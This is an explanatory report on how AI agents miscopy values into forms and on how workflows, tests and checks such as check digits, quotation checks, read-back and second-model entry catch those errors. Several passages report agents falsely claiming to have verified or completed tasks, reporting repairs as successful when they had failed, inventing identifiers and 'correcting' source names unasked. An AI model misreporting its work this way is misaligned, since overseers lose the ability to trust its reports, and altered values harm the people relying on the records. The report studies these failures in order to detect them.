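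The problem remained when the model rewrote the transcript and the correct text separately, so that it could not see the correct text while rewriting the transcript. The rewriting still hid 8 significant errors and caused false alarms in 5.9% of the acceptable transcripts that were written differently from the correct text.

These were speech transcripts, so the rates may not apply to agents that copy text. Losing 12 errors out of 263 barely changes an overall error rate, but it matters more if the hidden errors are the ones the test is meant to find, such as corrected names. For most form fields, a fixed rule such as "remove the spaces" is enough and cannot turn a wrong digit into the right one.

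Using a language model to judge the result has a similar weakness. GPT-6 Astra, which Li and Ray used as the judge for their main results, caught about 76% of the significant errors, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna caught 58%.

### Scoring what reached the target system

An agent's own report is poor evidence that it entered the right values. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), 35 of 45 failed runs ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent said it had verified every requirement. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), trusting the agent's report that a task was complete led to a false completion in 21 of 56 trials, while checking the system's state at the time of the report led to only one.

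In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) scored agents only on the changes they made to an application's data. The researchers built working copies of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar, and saved the contents of each database before and after every run. A program then listed each row the agent had added, deleted or altered. The agent passed only if it had made every expected change and no others, apart from details such as timestamps.

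Comparing all the data before and after a task catches damage that a search for the expected value would miss. If an agent enters a supplier's phone number in the right record but also overwrites another supplier's number, the search finds only the correct entry, while the full comparison finds both changes. The comparison still has to be strict. Agent-Diff's rules can require an exact value or only that the text contains it, and under the looser rule 77007000701 would pass for the order reference 7700700070 because it contains those digits in sequence.

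Without documentation for the services, the nine models passed between 29% (Llama 4 Scout) and 76% (DeepSeek V3.2) of the 224 tasks. The tasks involved work such as scheduling events and organising files, so these figures are not error rates for copying. The researchers ignored the agents' reports because an agent can claim success after failing. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect files in a new "hub" in the storage service Box. It used the wrong function, got empty responses and then claimed to have finished.

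The timing of the check matters too. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how agents operate parts of web pages, requires the agent to click "Save" or "Apply" where the page needs it, because an entry on the screen may not have been saved to the database. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also checks the system before each run, so that an agent can't pass by doing nothing when the right value was already there.

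A value can also change after the agent has checked it. In a variant of one task in *Incident-Arena* (2026), a separate process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent tested its repair before the fault returned and reported success. All 11 reports failed a check of the outcome. The setup was deliberately artificial, but ordinary software also changes values after entry. Excel, for example, can remove leading zeros. A tester should save and reopen the record before reading the result.

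### A test set with planted difficulties

An organisation can test its own workflow with made-up records, as VAREX does, so that it knows every correct answer. Some records should contain values that are likely to cause errors, and each of these records needs a control, a similar record without the difficult value.

| Difficulty | Planted value | Control | Likely cause if only the planted value fails |
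|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Jonson Electrcal Ltd | Johnson Electrical Ltd | Unrequested correction |
| Repeated digits | 7700700070 | 4819263057 | The model lost its place |
| Leading zeros | 00447710 | 12447710 | Software treated the value as a quantity |
| Ambiguous date | 03/04/2026 | 25/04/2026 | The agent assumed the wrong order |
| True blank | No VAT number | A VAT number | The agent invented a value |

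Control records, in which the source does contain the value, identify agents that leave a field blank regardless of the source. For example, an agent that never fills in the VAT box is correct on every record without a VAT number but fails every record that has one.

The tester has to decide what counts as correct before running the agent. For example, if another date in the record shows that the supplier writes the day first, 03/04/2026 should become 3 April. If nothing settles the order, the agent should ask about the date or flag it, and even a correct guess should count as a failure.

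The agent should then process the records in a test copy of the real system, with the usual instructions, form and screen size. The tester saves the state of the system before and after each run, and classifies each field as an exact copy, a permitted change, an alteration, an omission, an invention or a misplacement. A log of what the model received and wrote helps the tester find the cause of each error.

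The overall error rate on such a test will be higher than in everyday work, because a larger share of the test values are difficult. Suppose an agent alters 10% of names that look misspelt and 0.1% of other names. If half the names in the test look misspelt, the agent alters about 5% of all the names in the test. If only 2% of the names in the organisation's real records look misspelt, the expected rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. To estimate the everyday rate, the tester therefore needs a separate error rate for each kind of value and an estimate of how common each kind is in real records.

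### How many fields to test

A test without errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If an agent gets each field wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* fields is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one at which this chance is 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*.

If a tester finds no errors in *n* independent fields, the error rate is below about *3/n* with 95% confidence. This limit is the error rate *p* at which the chance of finding no errors, *(1 − p)ⁿ*, is 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05*, which is about −3. For small *p*, *ln(1 − p)* is close to *−p*, so *p* is about *3/n*.

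| Fields tested without an error | Error rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Only fields where the error could have occurred count towards the sample size, *n*. In a test with 800 source values and 200 true blanks, only the blanks count when measuring invention, so a perfect result puts the rate below 1.5%, not the 0.3% that would follow from counting all 1,000 fields. GPT-5.5 invented none of the 20 customer quotes in Usman's test, but by this rule its true rate of invention could still be almost 15%.

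The rule applies only if there are no errors. With one error, the upper limit rises to about *4.7/n*, and with two, to about *6.3/n*.

Errors tend to cluster on the same form, so counting forms is safer than counting fields. If an agent fills in 100 varied forms without an error, fewer than about 3% of similar forms should contain one, and this estimate is the same even if the 100 forms had 2,700 fields in total. Running the same record 100 times shows only how reliably the agent handles that record, so it does not count as testing 100 forms. The tester has to start counting again after a change to the model, the instructions or the form.

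## How can a workflow move values without letting the model rewrite them?

A workflow can prevent most copying errors by dividing the job between the model and ordinary software. The model matches source values to target fields, and the software copies the characters. The model never has to write a name such as "Jonson Electrcal Ltd", so it can't misspell or correct it.

Programmers make a similar distinction when one part of a program passes data to another. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) uses *pass-by-copy* to mean that a program writes the full value into the model's prompt. In *pass-by-reference*, the model gets a short label that stands for the value. An agent filling in a form usually has to see a value to identify it, but it can still answer with a label.

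### Choosing by number

The supplier's record shows how this works. Before the model sees the record, a program splits it into numbered items.

```
1  Legal name        Jonson Electrcal Ltd
2  Company number    00447710
3  Order reference   7700700070
4  Date              03/04/2026
5  Phone             020 7946 0018
6  IBAN              GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32
```

The model receives this list and the names of the form's fields, which may differ from the labels in the record. For each field, it returns the number of the matching item, or null if no item fits.

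```
registered_name: 1
company_number:  2
your_reference:  3
order_date:      4
telephone:       5
iban:            6
vat_number:      null
```

Another program then fills in the form.

```
for each field and number in the model's answer:
    if number is null:
        leave the field blank and report it
    else if there is no item with that number:
        reject the answer
    else:
        form[field] = convert(field, value of that item)
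```

The "convert" step applies the fixed rules set out earlier for dates, phone numbers and IBANs. The model can't drop a zero from the order reference, because it only writes the digit 3. It also can't invent a VAT number, because no item contains one.

The model can still choose the wrong item. If it answers 2 for the VAT number, the program will accurately copy the company number into the VAT box. The model can also answer null for a value that is in the list. If the VAT number isn't in the list and the schema doesn't allow null, the model has to choose one of the supplier's other values for the VAT box.

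The program will also copy any error made before the split, for example if a scanner misread a digit of the IBAN or a language model corrected "Electrcal" while transcribing the record. It should therefore take the text directly from the email, database or file whenever it can.

### A test with hospital guidelines

*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for models to answer clinical questions from written guidelines. The questions included which blood tests a patient with acute kidney injury needs on admission. In one version, the model had to copy the relevant sentences word for word. In the other, it returned line numbers, and a program assembled the answer from those lines.

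On 96 questions about a London hospital's guidelines, the open model gpt-oss-120b included more of the expected words when it chose lines by number than when it copied the text (recall of 94% against 83%). But it also included much more unrequested text. Precision fell from 79% to 54%, and the average answer grew from 45 words to 109, while the expected answers averaged 39. Three clinicians reviewed the answers built from line numbers and judged 60 complete without extra material, 28 too long and 8 slightly incomplete.

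Ive and colleagues prefer having the model return line numbers rather than copy the text, because a missing instruction could harm a patient. Copying had the higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall (77% against 63%). These scores compare each answer with an expected answer, so they do not show how often the copying model changed a word of the guideline. Using line numbers guarantees by design that every word comes from the source, but the model's choice of lines still needs testing, and it was often imperfect.

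Surplus text should be less of a problem in forms, because a schema can limit each field to one item. Choosing the right item may still be harder in longer sources. When GPT-5-mini selected lines from national guidelines of about 5,000 words, it chose so many that its answers averaged 441 words, compared with 69 when it copied.

### Values in the middle of a sentence

Many source values share a line with other text. If an email says "Please quote 7700700070 on all invoices" and the model selects that sentence by its number, the workflow would copy the whole sentence into the reference field. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) notes this limit of selecting sentences by number.

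One solution is to number the words and have the model give only the numbers of the first and last words of each value. The reference is the third word of the sentence, so the model answers "3 to 3". For the IBAN, it would give the numbers of the first and last of the six groups. The program that splits the text has to separate punctuation from words, or a reference at the end of a sentence will be copied with the full stop attached.

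Another solution is to let the model write the value and then look for the closest match in the source, which is how *A Unifying Scheme* handles models that fail to copy exactly. If the model writes "Johnson Electrical Ltd" where the source has "Jonson Electrcal Ltd", the software enters the source's version. This is riskier for identifiers. If an invoice lists the references 7700700070 and 7700700170 and the model writes 7700700270, both are one digit away, so the closest match is ambiguous. For identifiers, it is safer to require an exact match and stop if there is none.

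### Pointers and clipboards

The same idea works between tools. *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (Labate, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that stores each tool's output outside the model's context and gives the model a pointer, a short text that identifies the stored value. When the model put the pointer in its next tool call, software replaced it with the value. In one task, an agent passed on a molecule's description made up of 2,097,152 numbers, far more than the model could have read.

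In a second task, which an agent could complete with or without them, pointers cut average token use from 6,411 to 842 and time from 43 seconds to 11. Labate and colleagues did not measure copying errors. The savings depend on data size. In tests with small data structures, *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* found that pass-by-copy was generally more efficient, so the reason to use references for a short supplier record is accuracy.

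The model still has to write the pointer correctly. Labate and colleagues used pointers that end in a long random code, which is harder to copy than a single digit. But a miscopied code almost certainly matches no item, so the software can report the mistake. With plain numbers, a model that writes 3 instead of 2 selects another real item, and the software can't detect the error. A compromise is to add a word from the item's label to its number, as in "2-company", so the software can reject "3-company" if item 3 has a different label.

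The clipboard can already carry a value by reference. In *MatToolBench* (2026), a materials science benchmark, one command copies whatever is selected on the screen if the agent calls it without an argument. If the agent supplies text, the command copies that text instead, as the command in *ProSoftArena* does. A developer who wants exact copies could remove the option to supply text, at least for form fields.

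An agent can also fill the clipboard straight from a file. *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, describes an agent that had to put a 100-line document into a note-taking program. The agent loaded the file onto the clipboard with a command, then pasted the text into the open note, so the model didn't have to type any of the lines.

Sometimes a value needs to change form as it moves between applications. In *MagicCopy* (2026), the model receives a summary of the clipboard's contents and a sample of up to 10,000 characters. It writes a small program to transform the data, and the software runs the program and pastes the result. A mistake in the program can still damage the data, but a person can read the program and test it on inputs whose correct outputs are known.

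### Fixed values and plain scripts

Some fields don't need the model to decide anything. Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications, has a help page for customers whose agents enter wrong values, such as an incorrect due date or email address. One remedy it lists is changing the field's setting from "Let agent decide" to a specific value. On the supplier's form, the owner could fix the currency as GBP and the department as "Purchasing". This doesn't help with a name or reference that differs between records.

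A script can copy values that always appear in the same place. If a spreadsheet always has the company number in column B, someone can specify once that column B goes in the company number field, and a program can process every row. For 1,000 suppliers with seven fields each, a model that handles every record separately has to generate 7,000 entries. The script needs only seven column-to-field matches, which a person can check in a few minutes. The forum user whose agent sometimes invented dates had a task of this kind.

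A model can help to set up the script by matching column headings to fields. UiPath's *Pasting from multi-line tables into a web form* (2024) describes a product that pastes a table into a web form one row at a time. The product requires headings that match the form's fields, and offers a separate tool to link them if they don't. The user has to submit the form after every row, which gives them a chance to spot a wrong link on the first row.

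The workflow has to make the agent use these routes, since merely offering tools did not help the models in the DELEGATE-52 study.

### Controlling a model while it copies

Sometimes a model has to produce the text itself, for example when a copied clause is part of a longer answer. Researchers have tried to build copying into the model. CopyNet (2016) and pointer-generator networks (2017) could either copy a word from the source or choose one from their vocabulary. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) says that these designs helped models reuse words from the source but were not designed to copy every character exactly.

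In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published their own method, CopyGen, which adds three small trained networks to an existing model without changing the model itself. It works in three steps.

- **When to copy.** The software looks for the longest run of tokens at the end of the model's output that also appears in the source. If the run has at least five tokens, a small network decides whether the model is in the middle of a copy.
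- **How far to copy.** A second network proposes how many of the next source tokens to take. For scientific articles, the median proposal with the model Qwen3-8B was 197 tokens.
- **When to stop.** The software checks the proposed tokens one at a time and keeps them up to the first that fails. The median length that it kept was 140 tokens.

The check uses the scores that the model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The source margin is

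*margin = score of the source token − score of its strongest rival*.

A large positive margin means that the model scores the source token well above any other. Zhang and colleagues found that errors cluster where the margin is close to zero. Inside a passage, the correct token often scores just below another token. At the end of a passage, the next source token often scores just above the others, although the model should stop. The third network therefore adds a correction to each margin, and the software accepts a token if the result is above zero.

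In one of the paper's examples, a model copying a random key wrote "Ipv" where the source had "IPv". Suppose the capital P had a score of 14.0 and the small p 14.3. The margin would be −0.3, and the model alone would choose the small p. A correction of +1.2 would raise the margin to 0.9, and CopyGen would keep the capital. The correction has to depend on the context. Adding 1 to every margin raised the share of such keys that Qwen3-8B copied exactly from 67% to 71%, while the trained network raised it to 90%.

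The table gives the share of exact copies, averaged over three models with four to eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning means further training on examples of the task.

| Material | Model alone | With CopyGen | With fine-tuning only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 14% | 24% | 95% | 95% |
| Passages from scientific articles | 62% | 86% | 91% | 91% |
| Program code | 77% | 83% | 98% | 99% |
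| Random keys | 55% | 88% | 81% | 96% |
| Average | 52% | 70% | 91% | 95% |

CopyGen raised the average from 51.9% to 70.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning helped more than CopyGen on everything except the random keys. Fine-tuning almost solved the contract task, which required clauses in a particular JSON structure, so many of the failures there probably came from misunderstanding the task rather than miscopying.

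A decoder that blocked any text absent from the source averaged 51.6%, slightly below the unaided models, because it had no reliable way to identify where the requested passage began and ended.

CopyGen is currently of limited use for forms. It needs the model's internal activity and token scores at every step, which customers who reach a model through a company's API generally can't get. It also acts only after five tokens match the source. A model may write a company number in three or four tokens, so the number will be complete before CopyGen can act unless the words before it also match. The researchers did not test scanned documents with reading errors. Large models may not need CopyGen, as DeepSeek V4 Pro copied 99.2% of the random keys without it.

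### Closed lists for identifiers

A tool often needs an identifier that the user hasn't mentioned. For example, a user might ask about "the bonding station", which the database lists as S4. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent at a simulated factory that had to supply such a code. The agent searched for BOND-1, a station that did not exist, and the database returned no rows. Because the result was empty, the agent reported that the bonding station had no quality problems, when it actually had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

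Chethan, who works at Siemens, then ran a controlled test in May 2026 with Qwen3-32B, an open model. The agent answered 72 ordinary questions, using 12 tools in each of six simulated businesses, from aircraft parts to warehousing. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the agent made one up in 31 of the 72 calls (43%), and only 14 calls gave correct results. It invented reasonable-looking identifiers, such as TABLET-PRESS-1 for a machine that compresses tablets.

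The paper is inconsistent about the other 27 calls. Its results table lists them as valid queries that returned nothing, but its text includes 27 empty results among the 31 calls with invented identifiers. Either way, a query should return different messages for "no such station" and "no defects at this station".

Chethan's remedy was to have the software read the valid identifiers from the business's data and offer the agent only those. If an agent still sent BOND-1, the software would refuse the call before it reached the database and reply with the valid options, S1 to S6. With these closed lists in place, the agent invented no identifiers and answered all 72 questions correctly.

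The agent could only choose from the lists, so the absence of inventions is unsurprising. The correct answers are better evidence, since the agent could have picked the wrong station. Chethan also gave the tools information about each station, such as its possible defects, but concedes that a plain list would probably have prevented most of the inventions.

Most of the simulated businesses had only six stations, and every question concerned something that existed. If a user had asked about a paint shop that the factory didn't have, a list of S1 to S6 would have forced the agent to choose a wrong station. A closed list of identifiers therefore needs a "no match" option. A company with 50,000 suppliers has too many to show the model, but a search tool could return a few candidates, with their names and addresses, for the model to choose from.

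### Calls that are valid but wrong

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) extends this check to the whole tool call. Software treats its list of known tools as complete and rejects a call to any other tool. Before running a call, it also checks that every required argument is present, that there are no unknown arguments, and that each value has the right type and falls within any permitted list or range. A call to transfer "all of it" fails because the amount has to be a number.

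In September 2026, Iyer reported testing ten models with prompts designed to provoke bad tool calls. The models made 322 bad calls in 1,200 attempts, about 70% of them when writing calls as free text instead of through an interface that enforces a schema. The checker rejected all 322, but this was certain in advance because Iyer used the checker's list of tools to decide which calls were bad. Models of every size made bad calls, though the prompts make the rate a poor guide to everyday work.

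The checker can't detect a wrong value that satisfies the schema. Iyer wrote 400 calls that named one tool but used the arguments of another, and 61 of them (15%) passed because the two tools had similar fields. With a set of tools based on a public benchmark, 1.5% of such calls passed, perhaps because those tools had fewer fields in common.

The supplier's form has the same weakness. A closed list of supplier codes stops an agent from inventing a code but not from choosing another supplier's. A rule that company numbers have eight characters rejects 447710 but accepts 00447170, in which two digits are swapped. Selecting the value by number would prevent that swap, so the two methods work best together.

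An agent connected to several systems can also send correct data to the wrong one. If a customer database and a mailing-list program both offer a tool called "create_contact", software that uses the first match may add a supplier to the mailing list instead of the database. Iyer's checker prevents this by requiring the model to name the system. When Iyer tested the models on tools from several systems, 114 of their 154 bad calls involved a tool that more than one system offered.

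### Rules for the schema

A workflow can use a separate schema for the model's answers, one that accepts null for the VAT number even though the form requires an entry. If the model returns null, the software holds the form back and prompts someone for the number.

Every closed list in the workflow's schema should include "not stated", even if the form's own menu offers only "yes" and "no". If the model chooses "not stated", the software can stop before submission. The option still needs testing, because some models in Usman's experiments rarely used such an option.

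The software should also keep the raw value beside the converted one. If it stores only 2026-04-03 and the supplier turns out to write the month first, someone has to find the original document to correct the date. If it also stores 03/04/2026, a program can correct all of that supplier's dates at once. The software should copy the raw value directly from the source, because the model may introduce a mistake if it writes the value out.

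The table applies these rules to four fields of the supplier's form.

| Field | What the model may return | What the software stores |
|---|---|---|
| VAT number | An item number or null | Null, with a request for the missing number |
| Registered for VAT? | "Yes", "no" or "not stated" | "Not stated" |
| Date | An item number or null | 03/04/2026 and 2026-04-03 |
| Currency | Nothing, because the owner has fixed the value | GBP, marked as a default |

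## Which checks catch a wrong value before it is submitted?

If the model picks the wrong value, a program that copies values exactly will copy the wrong one. A workflow therefore needs checks between the agent's entry and the submit button. Check digits show whether a number is internally consistent. An evidence check compares a value with a passage in the source, and a read-back compares the finished form with the source. A second model or a person can also read the source independently.

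### Check digits

Some identifiers include check digits, which are calculated from the rest of the number. In the supplier's IBAN, GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32, the check digits are the 82 after the country code. Software can test them in three steps without access to the source.

1. Remove the spaces and move the first four characters to the end, which gives WEST12345698765432GB82.
2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. W becomes 32, E becomes 14, and so on, which gives 3214282912345698765432161182.
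3. Divide by 97. The remainder is 1, so the IBAN passes.

If the agent writes the more familiar 5678 instead of 5698, the number becomes 3214282912345678765432161182. The remainder is now 68, so the IBAN fails.

The IBAN test, which divides a long number by 97, detects every error in a single digit. Such an error changes the number by one to nine times a power of ten, which is never a multiple of 97. The test also detects any swap of two different neighbouring digits. An IBAN that an agent makes up at random has about a 1 in 97 chance of passing.

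Another supplier's valid IBAN also passes, because the test doesn't check who owns the account. If an agent copies the IBAN from the wrong invoice, the remainder is still 1.

When a number fails the test, the agent should go back to the source. If it only tries to make the number pass, it could change the check digits instead. For example, GB15 WEST 1234 5678 7654 32 passes the test but has the wrong account number. If the number in the source also fails, the supplier has to correct it.

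British VAT numbers also have check digits, so software can reject most that an agent makes up at random. The supplier's company number, order reference and date have no check digits.

### A passage for every value

In an evidence check, the agent has to copy the words from the source that support each value, such as "Company number 00447710". Software searches the source for those words and rejects the value if they are not there. An agent that invents a VAT number has no passage to copy, and if it invents a passage too, the software will not find it in the source.

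*BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) applies this rule to public datasets on battery aging. An agent looks for facts such as a battery's chemistry and capacity, first on the dataset's web page and then in the research paper about the dataset. It must support every value with an exact quotation and mark any fact it can't support this way as not stated. It may not, for example, guess the chemistry from the dataset's name. The software discards any value whose quotation does not appear in the source.

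Zhu and colleagues say that this turns most hallucinations into failures that software can detect, but they report no error rates. For this part of the system, they give only counts of datasets. The abstract describes 41 curated datasets, while a table lists 41 registered datasets, of which 12 had completed every stage.

*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) reports on the same check in a much larger project. A model proposed 6.8 million values from descriptions of about 410,000 plant and animal species, and software rejected 15% of them because the supporting quotation did not occur in the description. Some of the rejected values may have been right. Another language model had written the descriptions, so a matching quotation does not show that a value is true.

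The search can match a very short quotation by accident, as it would match "77" in the supplier's order reference. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), software accepts a quotation only if it is one unbroken passage of at least two words and eight characters. Under this rule, the agent would have to quote the company number with its label, because the number alone is a single word.

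Software also has to compare the value with the quotation. If it only checks that the value appears somewhere in the quotation, it will accept 447710 when the quoted number is 00447710. It should apply any permitted change of format, then compare whole numbers and whole names.

### Real passages that support the wrong value

A genuine quotation can come from a different field than the one being filled in. Wu, Li and colleagues found such a case in November 2026, in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*. They had two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus, read Chinese records of vibration tests on a satellite's solar panels and fill in 76 fields that controlled a later calculation.

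The records gave 65 g as the limit for the panels' response (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity). Qwen-plus also entered 65 g as the threshold for aborting a test, which the records did not state. Asking for quotations prevented this error in three of the five versions of the records tested. In the other two, the error passed the general check because the quoted sentence contained "65 g". Only a rule requiring the quotation to mention aborting removed it.

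An agent could also put the supplier's company number in the VAT box and quote "Company number 00447710". Requiring the quotation for this field to contain "VAT" would catch the mistake. Wu and colleagues tested a similar idea by swapping numbers within short summaries of their results, 30 times for each summary. A check that each number appeared somewhere in the results missed the swaps, while a check that matched each number to its place detected them all.

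Omissions are harder to detect this way because everything the agent did enter has a genuine quotation. Wu and colleagues planted one error that left out one of the three directions of vibration and another that listed one aborted test instead of two. Both passed the quotation check. An agent that copies only one of a supplier's two phone numbers can likewise support that number with an exact quotation.

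### Correct values that fail the check

Evidence checks also remove correct values. The full set of rules used by Wu and colleagues deleted 61 entries across ten outputs, 53 of them correct and 8 wrong. Twenty of the correct entries came from a single output. The rules usually deleted an entry because its quotation was abbreviated or incomplete. After the deletions, nine of the ten outputs contained no wrong values, but the researchers had finalised some rules after looking at the errors, so this result is probably too favourable.

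Achkar, Gollub and colleagues (2026) saw similar losses in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews*. They had a model extract details of the methods, such as search terms and selection criteria, from published systematic reviews, which are studies that collect and assess the existing research on a question. Software first searched the review's text for each supporting quotation, accepting approximate matches to allow for scanning errors. A second model, MiniCheck, then checked whether the quotation supported the value, and the software replaced any value that failed with null.

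Achkar and colleagues compared the output for 60 reviews with the original documents. In many of the partly filled records, the model had found the right information but the checks then deleted it, especially when it was spread over several sentences. They do not say how often this happened. Most form values are in one place, but a postal address or a delivery instruction may be spread out.

When a value fails a check, the agent should therefore try again or ask a question before leaving the field blank. Both teams asked the model again about the fields that had failed. Wu and colleagues also accepted quotations with gaps if every fragment occurred in the right order. The number of correct outputs that their strictest rules blocked fell from four to one on records they had not used to design these repairs.

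Asking for quotations can cause new errors. In one version of the records, accelerations were in metres per second squared. When Qwen-plus had to give quotations, it copied the numbers unchanged but labelled them g, so the 65 g limit became 637.7 g, almost ten times too high.

### Reading the form back

An evidence check happens before the value reaches the form, so it can't detect later changes. Excel may remove the leading zeros from 00447710, or a field's character limit may cut off the end of the IBAN. A read-back detects such changes by reading every field again after the agent fills in the form.

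```
for each field:
    expected = convert(field, source value)
    actual   = value now in the field
    if actual is not exactly the same as expected:
        hold the form and show both values
```

A program should compare the entered value with the expected one, since a model reading both could overlook a missing zero or an altered spelling. The program has to take the expected value directly from the source, because the agent's notes may already contain the error.

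The program should read the stored value where it can, because the screen may show a different value. A spreadsheet cell can display 00447710 while holding the number 447710. If the system allows drafts, the program can save one and reopen it before comparing the values. Otherwise it has to repeat the comparison after submission, when it can detect an error but not prevent it.

Read-back can't detect a wrong conversion rule. If the rule wrongly puts the month first in 03/04/2026, the program converts the source date to 4 March, finds 4 March in the form and reports no problem. The program also needs a list of which source value belongs in each field. If the list comes from an agent that has matched the company number to the VAT box, the program will accept the company number there.

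### Copying everything twice

In double data entry, two people type the same records independently, software compares the results, and a person settles the differences. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of studies published between 1978 and 2008. The average error rate was 0.29% of fields for single entry and 0.14% for double entry. Few of the studies compared the two methods directly, so the difference may be partly because organisations that used double entry were more careful in general.

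*Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports on four research sites that entered their data twice and compared the two versions. The comparison found errors in 0.02% of entries at the best site and 2.12% at the worst, where 44% of participants' records had at least one error. After a supervisor corrected them, the reported error rate was 0% at every site, but comparing two entries can't reveal mistakes that appear in both.

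Such mistakes probably explain part of the remaining errors in the studies that Garza and colleagues examined. If two people each got 0.29% of fields wrong, and their errors were independent, they would both get the same field wrong less than once in 100,000 fields. The actual error rate for double entry was more than 100 times as high. Two people can misread the same handwriting, and the person who settles a difference can choose the wrong value.

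Two runs of one model are even less independent, because the model reads the source the same way each time. When Wu and colleagues repeated their requests, DeepSeek gave the same value in every field, and Qwen-plus changed only one or two of 76. Comparing two runs of Qwen-plus could have revealed that the order of some tests changed from run to run. It would probably not have revealed the false abort threshold, which Qwen-plus gave for all five versions of the records when it did not have to quote.

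A different model was a better check here. Wu and colleagues planted 16 errors in fields that the calculation used, including the two omissions that had passed the quotation check. Requiring the two models to agree stopped the calculation for all 16 errors and for none of the 23 correct outputs. But this was one small set of test records, and different models can make the same error. For example, both might expect "Electrical" in the supplier's name and wrongly "correct" it in the same way.

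The effect depends on how many errors the two copies share. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 10,000 fields wrong, and a second copy also has 100 errors. The figures in the table hold if shared errors are identical and a person settles every difference correctly.

| Errors in both copies | Differences for a person to settle | Wrong values left |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 90 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 180 | 10 |

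A low number of differences can therefore mean either that the copies are accurate or that they contain the same errors.

The second model should copy the values itself, without seeing the first model's answers. Wu and colleagues also tried showing each model the other's output and asking it to find mistakes. DeepSeek found five of seven known errors by Qwen-plus and raised no false alarms. Qwen-plus found neither of DeepSeek's two errors and marked 13 correct fields as wrong. For three versions of the records, it proposed the same wrong abort threshold that it had entered itself.

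### Approval by a person

Some products show a person the agent's entries before they take effect. Microsoft's *Paste images and add files to quickly fill forms with AI* (2025) describes a toolbar for business forms that lists the AI's suggestions, where each came from and how many the user has yet to review. The form's designer can also exclude a field from AI suggestions, so a person has to fill it in. In an internal test with 22 people, AI assistance made form filling 29% faster, but Microsoft doesn't report how many errors users caught or missed.

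A review prevents errors only if the system holds the values until someone approves them. Wang's project prioritized facts about toxicity, physical hazards and trade restrictions in its review queue. On 29 May 2026, all 428,668 of these records were still waiting for review, but the public could already access them. Each record carried a warning that the data was for information only, which alerts readers to the risk but does not correct a wrong value.

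Reviewers also miss errors. Garza and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which people inspecting work had error rates of 16.4% to 30%. These figures are second-hand and do not concern forms filled in by AI, so they are only a rough guide. A reviewer might be more likely to miss an error like "Johnson Electrical Ltd", which looks more correct than the name in the source.

*An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which covers four drug trials, cites earlier research that found double entry far better than visual checking or reading the data aloud. The paper adds that this holds even if one person enters everything twice. For the most important fields, a reviewer could therefore type the value from the source without seeing the agent's entry, and software could compare the two.

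Few organisations can do this for every field. In BatteryLake, the model gives a confidence score with each value, and a person reviews those below a threshold. The threshold is stricter for important fields. The share of errors that remain is

*share accepted automatically × error rate among those values*,

provided that the reviewer corrects everything else. Suppose the software accepts 800 of 1,000 values, 4 of which are wrong, and sends the other 200 to a reviewer, 20 of which are wrong. A perfect reviewer leaves 4 errors, or 0.4%. A reviewer who misses a fifth of the errors leaves 8, twice as many.

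An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors, including wrongly corrected names and altered digits, in a test queue and counting how many they approve. Reviewers should see the source passage next to each entry.

### The supplier's form against every check

The table applies when the source is clean text, and its last column is based on judgement rather than measurement. The evidence check compares whole values and requires the quotation to include the field's label. The read-back uses the right conversion rules, but relies on the agent to match each field to its source value. A different model makes the second entry, and software compares the two copies before filling in the form.

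| Error | Check digits | Evidence check | Read-back | Second model | Person with the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name becomes Johnson Electrical Ltd | None | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it if it makes the same correction | Could easily miss it |
| Spreadsheet turns 00447710 into 447710 | None | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it | Needs to see the stored value |
| Order reference loses a zero | None | Detects it | Detects it | Usually detects it | Could easily miss it |
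| 3 April becomes 4 March | None | Misses it unless it converts the date | Detects it | Misses it if it assumes the same order | Needs to know the supplier's date order |
| Phone becomes +44 020 7946 0018 | None | Misses it unless it converts the number | Detects it | Usually detects it | Could easily miss it |
| IBAN has 5678 instead of 5698 | Detect it | Detects it | Detects it | Usually detects it | Could easily miss it |
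| Agent invents a VAT number | Usually detect it | Detects it | Detects it | Usually detects it | Should notice that the source has none |
| Company number goes in the VAT box | Usually detect it | Detects it | Misses it | Usually detects it | Should notice it |
| Agent leaves out the order reference | None | Misses it | Misses it | Usually detects it | Should notice it |

Some errors pass every check. If the agent opens the record of another supplier with a similar name, the IBAN is valid, the quotations are genuine and the form matches the record. A second model given the same record will find no error, and neither will a reviewer who compares the form only with that record. An ambiguous date gets through if the conversion rule, both models and the reviewer use the same wrong date format. A wrong order reference typed by the supplier also gets through, because every check treats the source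 as correct. Detecting these errors requires information from another source, such as the company register, the customer's own purchase order or a call to the supplier.
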